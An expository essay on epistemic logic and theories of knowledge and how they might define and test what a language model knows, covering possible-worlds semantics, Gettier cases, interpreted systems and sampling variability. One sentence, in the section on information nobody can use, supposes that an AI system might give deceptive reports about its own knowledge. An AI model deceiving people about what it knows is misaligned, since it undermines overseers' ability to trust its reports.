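# What it means to say that a language model knows something: definitions in epistemic logic and how to test them

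## Epistemic logic and how a language model answers

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what comes next from the text so far. People who build and study these programs often say that a model "knows" a fact, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but they rarely say what would make that claim true. Philosophers study the same question about people in epistemology, the theory of knowledge, and logicians have formalized part of it in epistemic logic. Stating the claim about a model precisely requires some of both, along with a rough picture of what happens inside the program between a question and its answer.

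### Worlds and arrows

Epistemic logic adds two symbols, K and B, to ordinary logic. If p is a statement, Kp means that some agent knows that p, and Bp means that the agent believes that p. The usual connectives keep their meanings, so ¬p means "not p" and p → q means "if p, then q". Because Kp is itself a statement, it can follow another K, and KKp means that the agent knows that it knows that p.

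Philosophers argued about such principles long before the notation existed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), the English philosopher Ralph Strode wrote down a general system of rules in 1387, and G. H. von Wright started the modern formal study in 1951. The version in common use goes back to Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), which defined K and B in terms of possible worlds.

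A possible world is a way things might be, described fully enough to settle whether each statement under discussion is true. An agent with limited information can rule out some worlds but cannot tell which of the rest is the actual one. The worlds it cannot rule out are called accessible. The agent knows p, written Kp, when p is true in every accessible world. Logicians draw an arrow from world x to world y when an agent in x could not rule out being in y, and they call the set of arrows the accessibility relation. Arrows have to start from every world, not just the actual one, because whether the agent knows that it knows p (KKp) depends on what it would know in the other worlds it considers possible.

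The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates this with Zoe, who wants to feed a hen, but not if a dog is around. She can't see the yard, but she has sharp hearing. The hen clucks constantly, and the dog never barks. To limit the possible worlds to three, suppose also that the dog goes into the yard only when the hen is there. Let p be "there is a hen in the yard" and q be "there is a dog in the yard". In fact there is a hen and no dog, so w2 is the actual world.

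| World | Hen (p) | Dog (q) | Arrows lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | yes | yes | w1, w2 |
| w2 (actual) | yes | no | w1, w2 |
| w3 | no | no | w3 |

Zoe can rule out w3 because she hears clucking, but nothing she can hear distinguishes w1 from w2, so the worlds accessible from w2 are w1 and w2. There is a hen in both, so Kp holds in w2, which means Zoe knows that there is a hen. There is a dog in w1 but not in w2, so Kq and K¬q both fail in w2. Zoe does not know that there is no dog, even though it is true. Kp also holds in w1, so KKp holds in w2, and Zoe knows that she knows there is a hen. Kq and K¬q also fail in w1, so she knows that she does not know whether there is a dog.

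### The axioms

Zoe's yard is a single model, while an axiom is a claim about every model of a certain kind. Logicians have found that most of the disputed axioms each match a simple condition on the arrows.

Unlike the other axioms, the closure axiom needs no condition on which worlds are accessible. (Textbooks call it K, which is also the symbol for the knowledge operator.) It is written K(p → q) → (Kp → Kq), meaning that an agent that knows p, and knows that p implies q, also knows q. If p and p → q are both true in every accessible world, then so is q, whichever worlds are accessible. So anyone who models knowledge with possible worlds has to accept closure. In this framework, an agent also knows every logical truth. Together, these two properties imply logical omniscience, the awkward result that an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows.

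The truth axiom, Kp → p, restricts knowledge to what is true. It corresponds to the relation being reflexive, meaning that every world has an arrow to itself. If the arrow from w3 to itself were replaced with arrows from w3 to w1 and w2, both accessible worlds would have a hen in the yard. By the rule for K, Zoe would then "know" in w3 that there is a hen in the yard, even though the yard is empty.

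Positive introspection, Kp → KKp, means that an agent that knows something knows that it knows it. The matching condition is transitivity, which means that if arrows run from x to y and from y to z, one also runs from x to z. If we add an arrow from w1 to w3 in the table, Zoe still knows in w2 that there is a hen, since she can reach only w1 and w2 from there. In w1 she no longer knows it, because w3 has become accessible. Since w1 is accessible from w2, KKp is false in w2 although Kp is true. Transitivity requires the missing arrow from w2 to w3. Once it is added, Kp fails in w2 as well, and the axiom holds again.

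Under negative introspection, ¬Kp → K¬Kp, an agent that does not know something knows that it does not. This requires the relation to be Euclidean: if arrows run from x to y and from x to z, one also runs from y to z. Suppose Zoe can tell from clucking that the yard is not empty but draws no conclusion from silence. Then w1 and w2 keep their old arrows, while w3 gets arrows to all three worlds. In w3 there is no hen, so she does not know that there is one. But w2 is accessible from w3, and in w2 she does know it, so in w3 she cannot rule out that she knows. The relation is not Euclidean because w3 has arrows to both w2 and itself, but no arrow runs from w2 to w3. Hintikka rejected negative introspection on similar grounds: someone with little information may consider possible a situation in which they have learned more, but in that situation they would no longer consider the original one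 possible.

These matches hold in both directions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's theorem for truth and positive introspection, each axiom holds throughout a set of worlds and arrows, whatever the facts in each world, if and only if the arrows meet its matching condition. One can therefore argue about an axiom by arguing about the arrows, which is often easier.

### Belief, and the named systems

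People can believe false things, so we need separate arrows for belief. Suppose a neighbour plays a recording of a hen whenever the yard is empty, without Zoe knowing. She now hears clucking in all three worlds, so her information rules out none of them, and for knowledge every world is accessible from every other. But she takes it for granted that there is a hen, so her belief arrows from each world lead only to w1 and w2. She therefore believes p in all three worlds, although p is false in w3. Her belief is true in w2, but Kp is still false there because w3 is accessible for knowledge.

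Zoe's belief arrows are not reflexive, since w3 has no belief arrow to itself. They are transitive, Euclidean and serial. Seriality means that at least one arrow leaves every world, and it matches the requirement that beliefs be consistent. If no arrow left a world, Zoe would believe every statement there, including contradictions, because there would be no accessible world where the statement was false. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) sets out the combinations of conditions that define the standard systems.

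| System | Axioms | Arrows |
|---|---|---|
| T | closure, truth | reflexive |
| S4 | closure, truth, positive introspection | reflexive, transitive |
| S5 | closure, truth, positive and negative introspection | reflexive, transitive, Euclidean |
| KD45 (for belief) | closure, consistency, positive and negative introspection | serial, transitive, Euclidean |

The S5 row includes more than it needs, because truth and negative introspection together imply positive introspection. Truth corresponds to a reflexive relation, and negative introspection to a Euclidean one. If a relation with both properties has an arrow from x to y, it also has one from x to itself, so the Euclidean condition gives an arrow from y back to x. Every arrow therefore runs both ways. If there is also an arrow from y to z, then y has arrows to both x and z, so the Euclidean condition gives one from x to z. The relation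 is therefore transitive, which corresponds to positive introspection.

Philosophers still disagree about which system best describes knowledge, and about positive introspection in particular. *Epistemic logic* (2009), a textbook chapter, presents Hintikka's logic of knowledge as S4 under a different interpretation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists S4 only as one of the closest candidates, because Hintikka did not use quite the models described above. Many computer scientists use S5 for knowledge and KD45 for belief because they often want agents that reason about their own information as fully as logic allows.

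In the recording example, with every world accessible from every other, Kp is false everywhere, so Zoe knows, and therefore believes, that she does not know there is a hen. That is a strange description of someone fooled by a recording, who would surely say that she knows. Adding the principle that whoever believes p believes that they know p makes matters worse. Suppose an agent believes p without knowing it. By negative introspection it knows that it does not know p, and since knowledge implies belief, it believes this too. By the new principle it also believes that it does know p. KD45 forbids such contradictory beliefs, so the agent can never believe anything it does not know, and K and B become equivalent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this result to Kraus and Lehmann in 1986. Each assumption looks harmless alone, which is a good reason to check axioms for K and B together.

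### From a prompt to an answer

Nothing so far depends on what the agent is made of. A language model first splits text into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary of possible tokens is fixed, usually at tens or hundreds of thousands. Given a prompt, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary as the possible next one. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, works through the calculation with numbers small enough to follow.

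A language model's answer depends on two sorts of numbers, weights and activations. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed and are the same for every prompt. The program computes the activations from the weights and a particular prompt, layer by layer, as it runs. Each token position has its own list of activations, called a vector. A mechanism called attention mixes in information from earlier positions, so the vector at the last position can reflect the whole prompt and not only its final word. A model must therefore store whatever it retains from training in its weights, and it holds what it picks up from a prompt only in activations.

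In the tutorial's toy example, the prompt is "refund order please" and the last vector is (1.0, 0.5), though real vectors are far longer. The vocabulary has four entries, each with its own fixed vector in the weights. The entry for looking up the order has the vector (2.0, 1.0). Multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding the results gives this entry a score of 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The other three entries, for escalating the case, asking for clarification and denying the request, score 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

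A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. The top entry gets 12.18 / 19.13, or 0.637, and the others get 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019.

The program then has to pick a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so it would pick the lookup entry about 64 times in 100. The program can change these probabilities by dividing the scores by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. A temperature of 0.5 raises the top entry's probability to 0.869, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.453. Temperature zero would mean dividing by zero, so in practice it is usually another name for greedy decoding. The program adds the chosen token to the text and runs the whole calculation again for the next one, so every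 later token depends on the earlier choices. With 50,000 tokens to choose from, there are about 9.5 × 10^93 possible continuations just 20 tokens long.

### Why the same question gets different answers

Sampling is the most obvious reason. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3, then about three people in ten who ask will get "no", even though the weights and prompt are identical. The randomness enters when the program draws a token, after it has computed the probabilities. The draw is only pseudo-random. Hydari and Iqbal point out that two copies of a model will produce the same text if they have the same prompt, settings, stream of pseudo-random numbers and arithmetic. Models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer also sample that chain token by token, so two runs have many more chances to diverge.

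Also, two people who type the same question may well give the model different prompts without noticing. The prompt usually includes hidden instructions and the conversation so far, and it may include documents that other software has retrieved.

The last source of variation remains even with greedy decoding. Computers round numbers as they add them, so (a + b) + c can differ very slightly from a + (b + c). Companies that run models process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. Willison (2025) quotes the company Thinking Machines Lab as saying that identical requests get different results mainly because the load on the servers, and hence the batch size, varies. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that these tiny differences can swap the order of two tokens whose scores are nearly equal, after which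 the two answers may differ.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much token probabilities vary from run to run. They took four models small enough to run on one graphics processor, from Google, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and gave them exam questions in batches of 2 to 16, varying the other questions in the batch. They compared runs only up to the point where the texts diverged, so that every comparison involved the same preceding words. In all four models, probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied significantly, by about as much at 0.2 as at 0.8, while those close to 0 or 1 varied much less. An answer that gets nearly all the probability should therefore be fairly stable under this kind of noise, but an answer near a tie may not be.

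### Justified true belief

Epistemic logic takes the accessible worlds as given and derives what follows. Epistemologists have mostly asked instead what must be added to a true belief to make it knowledge. Discussion usually starts with the "traditional" analysis, on which someone knows that p if and only if p is true, they believe that p, and they are justified in believing it. The analysis may be less traditional than its name suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) calls its supposed wide acceptance "a convenient fiction" and notes that the people who spelled it out were mainly its twentieth-century critics.

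The truth condition restates the truth axiom. Believing p here means having settled the question, not just thinking p fairly likely. The justification condition rules out lucky guesses. For example, a man who feels sure for no reason that a coin will land tails does not know it, even if he turns out to be right. The condition does not require anyone to have defended the belief. Most people have never tried to justify the belief that five plus five is ten, but they still know it.

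In 1963 Edmund Gettier published two cases in which all three conditions hold but knowledge seems to be absent. In one, Smith has strong evidence that his acquaintance Jones owns a Ford. Smith has no idea where his friend Brown is, but he picks a city at random and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. The inference is valid, so if Smith is justified in believing that Jones owns a Ford, he is justified in believing the whole statement. Jones does not own a Ford and is driving a rented car, but Brown is, by coincidence, in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and justified, yet hardly anyone would say that he knows it. Nearly all epistemologists now accept that such cases refute the analysis. The Gettier problem is to find the condition that would repair it, and no proposed repair has won wide acceptance.

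Under the possible-worlds rule, Smith does not know. His evidence leaves open a world in which Jones rents the car and Brown is in Boston, and in that world his belief is false. But the same evidence would leave that world open even if Jones did own the Ford, so Smith still wouldn't know that Jones owned it, even though most people would call his evidence good enough. If every conceivable error counts as an accessible world, almost nobody knows even ordinary facts such as who owns a particular car.

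## Deciding who the knower is and which possibilities count

We need to say what "the model" refers to before asking which errors a language model's information rules out. People use the term for a file of weights, for those weights running on a particular prompt, and for a product such as a chatbot that can search the web. These have access to different information, so they can differ in what they know.

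### Weights, prompts, conversations and tools

Suppose a city elected a mayor named Alvarez on 3 March, and a language model's training ended the previous autumn. Let p be the proposition that Alvarez won that election.

| Candidate knower | Information about the result | Does it know p? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights alone | None | No |
| Weights with a prompt containing a news article on the result | The article | Yes, if such articles are reliable |
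| One conversation | Whatever the user and the model have written so far | Only once the result has come up |
| Model with web search | Whatever pages the search returns | Yes after a successful search; before it, the answer depends on where the knower ends |

The weights would have been the same if Alvarez had lost. A model might still correctly name her as the winner because she led the early polls, but that would be a good guess, not knowledge. Weights also cannot answer anything without a prompt, so "the weights know p" describes how a model with those weights responds to a range of prompts that don't give the answer away.

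A conversation can gain knowledge partway through and can also lose it, because a model can take in only so much text at once and the software may drop the oldest messages. *What Can Machines Know?* (Fagin, Halpern and Vardi, 1986) points out that an agent that never forgets generally needs unlimited memory. The knower could also be the character that a chatbot plays. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) locates such a character in the conversation and not in any one model, since several models may take turns producing its lines. On that view, the character could keep what it learned even after a change of weights. Philosophers have not settled how to count these possible knowers, and *Where is the Mind?* (2026) is one of several recent papers on the problem.

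When a model can search, an analyst has to decide whether the search index is part of the knower. *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) describes the same choice for a message buffer, the part of a network that holds messages not yet delivered. The buffer can be treated as an agent or as part of the surroundings. If the search index is part of the knower, the system has the news about Alvarez before anyone asks. If it isn't, the system only has a way to find out. Either choice can be right, depending on the purpose. Someone studying what training put into the weights should switch search off and keep the news out of the prompt. Someone deciding whether to rely on a product's answers should test the whole product.

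### Propositions and sentences

A proposition is something that is true or false in each possible world. Different sentences can express the same proposition, as "Canberra is the capital of Australia", "Australia's capital city is Canberra" and "Canberra est la capitale de l'Australie" do. A sentence can also express different propositions at different times. "Alvarez is the mayor" will express a different proposition in ten years than it does now, and that later proposition may be false, so a claim about a recent fact should include a date.

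The operator K applies to propositions, so whether Kp holds does not depend on how p is worded. A model that knows p in English also knows it in French, though it may not understand the French question, or may give an answer under one wording that it fails to give under another. A wrong answer to a single paraphrase is therefore evidence against Kp but not proof. A right answer to a single wording is weak evidence for Kp, since the model may have learned only that string of words. Anyone testing Kp has to decide in advance which sentences count as expressing p and how many of them the model may get wrong.

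Wording can matter a good deal. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) proposes that two states hold the same belief only if they agree under every question, both now and after the same new evidence. For an ideal observer, a list of 64 observations and a summary of the counts would produce the same belief. In the paper's experiments, the form of the evidence and the question both mattered. When the researchers told a model a rate, no further evidence moved its answer to one question, but under a second question with the same correct answer, the rate carried only as much weight as 54 observations.

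If propositions are sets of worlds, "2 + 2 = 4" and a theorem that took centuries to prove are the same proposition, because both are true in every world. Anyone who knows one therefore knows the other, which is another form of logical omniscience. Names cause a similar problem. The morning star and the evening star are both Venus, an example that Fagin and colleagues credit to Frege. If both names stand for Venus in every world, then anyone who knows that the morning star is Venus also knows that the evening star is Venus, even if they have never heard that the two are the same. For a test, the safest paraphrases are those that any competent reader would immediately recognize as equivalent.

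### Knowledge as information in a system's state

Computer scientists had to say what machines know when they designed networks whose parts exchange messages over unreliable lines. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge* (1990), Halpern and Moses treated communication as a change in what the system knows. The version in Fagin and colleagues' textbook is called interpreted systems.

The analyst divides the system into agents and an environment. Each agent has a local state, which contains all the information available to it, and the environment's state covers everything else that matters. These states together form a global state, and a run is one complete history of global states. The analyst also chooses which runs are possible. Two situations in these runs are indistinguishable to an agent if its local state is the same in both. The agent knows p if p is true in every situation it cannot distinguish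 from the actual one.

Sergot (2008), in *'Interpreted Systems' and Epistemic Logic*, works through an example in which a sender has to pass one bit, 0 or 1, to a receiver over a line that may lose messages but never alters them. The sender repeats the bit until it gets an acknowledgement. Once the receiver has the bit, it sends acknowledgements forever. Three situations are possible if the bit is 0, and three matching ones if it is 1.

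| Situation | Sender's local state | Receiver's local state |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | nothing received |
| b | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0, acknowledged | 0 |

The receiver does not know the bit in situation a, because its state would be the same if the bit were 1 and had not arrived. It knows the bit in b and c. The sender's state is the same in a and b, so in b it does not know that the receiver has the bit. It does know this in c, because the acknowledgement could only have come if the receiver had the bit. But the receiver's state is the same in b and c, so it never knows that the sender knows the bit arrived.

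For a language model, the local state could be its weights and the text and activations the program currently holds, and the environment could be everything else, including cities and their mayors.

### Why S5 holds even for a thermostat

Two situations are indistinguishable here when the agent has the same local state in both, and this definition alone determines which axioms hold. If s(x) is the agent's local state in situation x, there is an arrow from x to y whenever s(x) = s(y).

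- Since s(x) = s(x), every situation has an arrow to itself, and the relation is reflexive.
- If s(x) = s(y), then s(y) = s(x), so every arrow runs both ways and the relation is symmetric.
- If s(x) = s(y) and s(y) = s(z), then s(x) = s(z), so it is transitive.

Mathematicians call a relation with these properties an equivalence relation. It is also Euclidean, because if s(y) and s(z) both equal s(x), they equal each other. The relation is therefore reflexive, transitive and Euclidean, as S5 requires, so closure, truth and both kinds of introspection hold. The derivation uses no facts about what the agent is made of or what it can do.

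Suppose that in every run under consideration, a thermostat's switch is closed when the room is below 20 °C and open otherwise. When the switch is closed, the thermostat knows that the room is cold. It knows this in every situation with the switch closed, so it also knows that it knows. When the switch is open, it does not know that the room is cold, and it knows that it does not know. Fagin and colleagues accept this sort of result and write that it is useful to ascribe knowledge "even to wires". Their notion of knowledge is external, meaning that someone reasoning about the system ascribes the knowledge to it. The agent need not have computed anything or be able to answer a question.

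No behaviour could show that such a system violates S5. Suppose a model's state occurs only in situations where p is true, but the model answers "I don't know" when asked about p and "no" when asked whether it knows. Kp and KKp are still both true. An experiment could refute Kp by finding a situation in which the state is the same and p is false, but no experiment could find a case where Kp is true and KKp is false. So the derivation gives no reason to expect a language model to report accurately on its own knowledge. To measure whether it does, researchers need a definition under which introspection can fail.

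The result also depends on how finely the analyst describes the model's state. If the state includes every activation, two prompts that differ by one space usually put the model in different states, so it counts as distinguishing them even if its answers never differ. Similarly, if the prompt contains an encrypted but accurate article on Alvarez's victory, and the key is the same in every run, the model knows who won under this definition even if it cannot decrypt any of the article. Sergot notes that cryptographers sometimes want this notion of knowledge because they ask whether an agent has enough information in principle to decode a message, but it doesn't reliably show what a chatbot can tell its users.

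### The flawed corpus

If the analyst allows enough runs, the same definition gives the opposite result, and the model knows almost nothing about the outside world. The weights depend on the world only through the training process and the text it uses. In a possible world where Australia moved its capital to Sydney, every document in the training corpus could still be identical to ours because of mistakes, hoaxes and outdated reference books. The same training run would then produce the same weights, so the model would be in the same state even though Canberra was not the capital. Under this definition, the model therefore does not know that Canberra is the capital. The same argument works for almost any fact outside the computer, but not for logical truths or facts about the model's own state.

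Fagin and colleagues face this issue with a knowledge base, a program that stores facts and answers queries about them. Assuming, among other things, that the outside world stays fixed and that the program receives only true statements, they prove that it knows exactly what follows logically from the statements it has received. The proof requires the statements to be true. If the program could have received the same statements in any world, then every claim about the outside world that is not a logical truth would be false in some world where the program had stored the same statements, so it would know none of those claims.

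We can't decide which possibilities count by keeping the more numerous kind. In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (2021), Alex Flint, an independent researcher, considers someone who grows up without technology and then learns to use a search engine. He observes that there are far more physically possible ways for a search engine to give wrong information than to give right information. Worlds with bad search engines, like those with bad corpora, are in the majority, so we need some other reason to set them aside.

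### Relevant alternatives

Many philosophers hold that a knower has to rule out only the relevant alternatives. In Fred Dretske's 1970 example, a visitor to a zoo sees a zebra. A mule cleverly painted with stripes would look the same, but the visitor has no reason to suspect a trick and does not have to rule one out to know that the animal is a zebra. In David Lewis's 1996 version, which uses possible worlds, someone knows p if their evidence eliminates every possibility in which p is false, except those that one may properly ignore.

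Let R be the set of relevant worlds. Kp holds if p is true in every world in R where the model is in the same state as in the actual world. R has to include the actual world, or the model could "know" something false. Leaving out any other world needs a justification, because an analyst who could exclude worlds freely could make the model "know" any true p.

The best justification for a choice of R probably comes from how the training text was produced. Thousands of people with independent access to Australian politics have written that Canberra is the capital, and it is hard to think of a real process that would have misled them all. The population of a small village may appear on only one web page, where a typing error would be ordinary. R should include worlds with that error, so a model that gives the right figure may still not know it. Researchers can investigate this by asking how many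 independent sources a fact has, how often sources of that kind are wrong, and whether there is a working way to correct their errors.

Other limits on which possibilities count depend on the purpose of the claim. A quizmaster can ignore the possibility that official advice on a drug's dose has changed since training ended, but a pharmacist cannot. The same weights may then know the dose for one purpose and not for the other. Lewis accepted this kind of result for people, while others regard it as a reason to reject the approach. An engineer may also exclude hardware faults because a colleague is testing for them. Fagin and colleagues leave the choice of runs to the designer or the analyst, who presumably has a model of what can happen. That is reasonable for a network with a written specification. Nobody has such a specification for the internet, so researchers should state R openly before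 they look at the language model's answers.

The zebra also raises a problem about closure. If the animal is a zebra, it is not a painted mule. The visitor seems to know that it is a zebra but, having checked nothing, hardly seems to know that it is not a painted mule. Dretske concluded that closure fails. With a fixed R, closure holds, and the visitor knows that there is no painted mule only because the analyst left painted mules out. In the same way, a model that knows Canberra is the capital also knows that its corpus is not wrong about this, although its state contains no information about whether the corpus is right. Lewis instead let the relevant worlds change with the conversation. Once someone mentions painted mules, they become relevant, and the visitor temporarily no longer knows that the animal is a zebra. A fixed R is easier to test against, as long as nobody reports what R guarantees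 as a finding about the model.

Using the same set R of relevant worlds for every world also preserves S5, because having equal states is still an equivalence relation on a smaller set of worlds. If the relevant worlds are instead those close to the starting world, the accessibility relation may not be transitive, and then a model can know p without knowing that it knows p.

### Information that nobody can use

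Flint wanted a definition of knowledge that did not begin with an agent. His series of posts *The accumulation of knowledge* (2021) appeared on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on keeping AI systems to their intended goals. In it, he asked what it would mean, in terms of physics, for knowledge to build up in one region of a closed system. His reason was partly practical. In a discussion under *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021), he explained that he would like to find out whether his robot vacuum cleaner had acquired a sophisticated understanding of human psychology. He did not want to rely on what it reported, since it might be deceptive.

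An obvious candidate is mutual information, which measures how much the state of one thing reveals about another. The entropy H(X) is, roughly, the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to determine X. Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), is the average number of those questions that learning Y saves. Suppose an object is equally likely to be in any of eight places in a shipping container, and a computer with a camera records which one. The computer's memory has three bits of mutual information with the object's position.

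But the light that reaches the camera also strikes the computer's case, disturbing its electrons and chemical bonds in ways that depend on where the object is. Over time the case may also come to carry a great deal of information about the object, yet it seems wrong to say that the case knows where the object is. Flint next counted only digital states, such as the bits in memory. This excludes the case, but a machine that only stores video still has at least as much information as one that turns the video into a usable map, because processing adds no new observations. Under this definition, making the map could never increase knowledge, which would be odd.

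Another weakness is that mutual information can be positive even when a model's answers are always false or don't settle whether p is true. Suppose p is true half the time and a model always gives the wrong answer about it. Its answer has one bit of mutual information with the truth, the most possible. If another model answers correctly 75% of the time, whether p is true or false, the mutual information is about 0.19 bits, but its answer doesn't settle whether p is true. The interpreted-systems definition requires a model's state to settle p, so it excludes the second model if that model's state contains only its answer. It still counts the first model as knowing whether p is true, even though the model always gives the wrong answer.

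Flint's last attempt at a definition tied knowledge to action. For example, a go-kart's computer might see a right turn coming and plan for it. If someone swapped in a left turn at the last moment, the go-kart would do worse than if it had been approaching a left turn all along. A cruder go-kart that drives straight until it hits a wall would do no worse after the swap, even if it stored all its sensor data on a hard drive. The drop in performance could therefore measure how much the system had come to know. Flint's counterexample is a ship whose crew draws an accurate map of a coastline and then sinks with it. Nobody acts on the map, yet he thinks knowledge was accumulating on board. He ended the series without a definition that satisfied him.

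One reader objected that the sunken map and the cruder go-kart's hard drive should be treated the same, since a person could recover either and learn from it, and they differ only in how much computation it would take to use them. Another reader defended mutual information and accepted that a rock has knowledge of human affairs. Flint answered that he was looking for information in a form ready for action. That requirement seems right for predicting what a language model will do, since its activations may contain information about p that no later step uses. A person who wants to extract that information with other tools may not care whether the model uses it.

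### Knowledge as a stored set of sentences

An older approach in AI defines a machine's knowledge in terms of what the machine has stored. In the simplest version, an agent has a list of sentences it accepts, and it knows p if p is true and a sentence expressing p is on the list. The 1986 paper by Fagin and colleagues contrasts this approach with its own, in which a machine knows whatever information its state carries.

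A thermostat has no such list, so it knows nothing. The encrypted article about Alvarez gives a model no knowledge either, unless the model comes to accept a sentence about her victory. Closure fails if a list includes "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "If Canberra is the capital of Australia, Sydney is not", but not "Sydney is not the capital of Australia". Positive introspection fails if the list includes p but not "I know that p". An experiment could reveal any of these gaps in a model's list.

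An account that describes an agent by a list of the sentences it accepts permits any list. The agent can accept a sentence without accepting a paraphrase or an obvious consequence of it. But an agent that accepted "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and not "Australia's capital is Canberra" would seem to have memorized a string of words rather than a fact. A language model also has no list of accepted sentences that researchers can read, so they have to define acceptance by a test, such as whether the model gives "true" a probability above 0.9 across a chosen set of prompts. What a model stores may not resemble sentences at all, and could be closer to a causal model of how one thing affects another.

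Fagin and colleagues' knowledge base combines the two approaches. It stores a list but counts as knowing everything that follows from it. To answer a query, it has to compute whether the answer follows, which may take many steps, and a language model attempting something similar could make a mistake at any of them. A definition of Kp for a language model therefore has to specify whether it covers only what the model can produce directly or also what it could work out and, if so, with how much computation.

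## Choosing a definition of knowledge

Philosophers disagree about what separates knowledge from a correct guess, and about how many of the consequences of p someone must believe to know p. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) rewrites five definitions from the philosophical literature as conditions on a language model. Researchers can turn most of these conditions into tests, although several differ from what the cited philosophers proposed.

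Most of these definitions use belief. Fierro and colleagues say that a model believes p if it assigns high confidence to p compared with the alternatives. The comparison matters because a model may give a fairly high probability to any grammatical sentence. To believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia, a model has to favour Canberra clearly over Sydney and Melbourne. Fierro and colleagues don't specify how clearly. Other researchers, such as Gekhman and colleagues, measure knowledge by degrees instead of setting a cut-off.

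### True belief and its consequences

Crispin Sartwell argued in 1992 that knowledge is merely true belief. The usual objection is that a lucky guess can be true without being knowledge. Sartwell answered that a guess is not a belief, because a belief has to belong to a system of beliefs. He wrote that nobody can believe Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes) without related beliefs.

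Fierro and colleagues define belief+, a stronger notion than belief. A model believes+ p if it believes p, believes everything that follows logically from p, and believes nothing that implies that p is false. It knows p if p is true and it believes+ p.

Requiring belief in every consequence of p goes much further than Sartwell's remark supports. Someone who believes Goldbach's conjecture needs some beliefs about even numbers and primes. But the conjecture has a separate consequence for every even number above two, and no person or model has considered them all. Belief+ therefore brings back logical omniscience, now as a condition for knowing anything. A tester can only sample the consequences, as Fierro and colleagues recommend, so a model that passes has shown only that it believes p and some of its consequences.

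The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "lightweight" sense of "know", accepted by some philosophers, that requires only true belief. If a teacher asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, the right reply seems to be the number who answer "Vienna", whatever their reasons.

Most research on what language models know uses roughly this standard. In the LAMA test, which Petroni and colleagues introduced in 2019, researchers turn facts from a database into sentences with a blank, and count a fact as known if the model fills the blank correctly. One wording is enough, even though a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" and a longer version of the sentence with "Hamburg". Researchers who edit facts inside models often switch standards. They use one wording to decide what the model knows before the edit, but test paraphrases to decide whether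 the edit worked.

Kassner and colleagues came closer to belief+ in 2021 by adding a "belief bank" to a model. The bank stores the model's answers, and a separate program tries to label each one true or false so that they break as few important logical constraints as possible. Each new question is then given to the model with some of its earlier answers. The bank covers only a sample of logical consequences and can still contain contradictions.

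### Justified true belief

The next definition is the traditional analysis of knowledge as justified true belief. Fierro and colleagues take "justified" to mean "partially interpretable", so that someone can find a rationale for the answer, possibly after the fact. They say researchers can trace an answer to documents in the training data, or have the model write out its reasoning or cite sources. Researchers could also use the model's probability for an answer, provided it is well calibrated, so that answers with a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. Few researchers claim to have established justification. Hase and colleagues adopt this definition and therefore write about models' beliefs, finding it harder to say that a model knows something.

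Fierro and colleagues attribute the definition of knowledge as justified true belief to Robert Nozick and write that Gettier challenged it in 1963. But Nozick is known for a different theory, which he published in 1981. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that knowledge requires sensitivity, meaning that the person would not believe p if p were false. Gettier's paper would be a safer citation for justified true belief, since he sets out three versions of the analysis there in order to attack them.

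Treating "justified" as meaning "interpretable" is a more serious problem than the misattribution. Suppose researchers find that a model calls a doctor "he" only because most doctors in its training text were men. They have fully interpreted the answer, but it is still unjustified, even if the doctor is a man.

A tester could also use at least two other accounts of justification. Evidentialists hold that a belief is justified if it fits the believer's evidence. Process reliabilists hold that it is justified if it comes from a process that produces a high proportion of true beliefs. Reliability is easier to measure in a model, because the tester can ask many questions of the same sort and count the correct answers. But the tester has to decide which questions are of the same sort. A model might be right about nearly all national capitals and wrong about most village populations, so its answer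 about the capital of a tiny island state could look reliable when grouped with questions about capitals and unreliable when grouped with questions about small places.

A person can also have good reasons for a belief but hold it for bad ones. In the encyclopedia's example, Ingrid ignores excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous, then comes to believe it is dangerous because a black cat crosses the street. This is hard to check in a language model, because the model can write a sound explanation for an answer it reached in some other way.

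### Knowledge as a primitive

Timothy Williamson argues in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that it was a mistake to try to break knowledge down into components. He takes knowledge to be more basic than belief and uses it to explain belief. In his view, to believe that a tree is a sequoia is, roughly, to act as if you knew that it was.

In Fierro and colleagues' version, a model knows p if its "knowledge bank" includes p. On the most extreme reading, the bank is the whole model, so the model knows whatever it outputs. A less extreme reading would require a separate component that holds known facts. They report that nobody has identified such a component in an ordinary model, though some researchers have added layers that might serve as one.

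Neither reading matches Williamson's view. He calls knowledge the most general factive mental state, and a state is factive if one can be in it only when p is true. Remembering that it rained is a more specific factive state. Fierro and colleagues describe truth on this view as relative to the agent, and their formal version drops the truth axiom. On their version, if the bank is everything the model outputs, a model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia knows that Sydney is the capital. Williamson would deny this because Sydney is not the capital.

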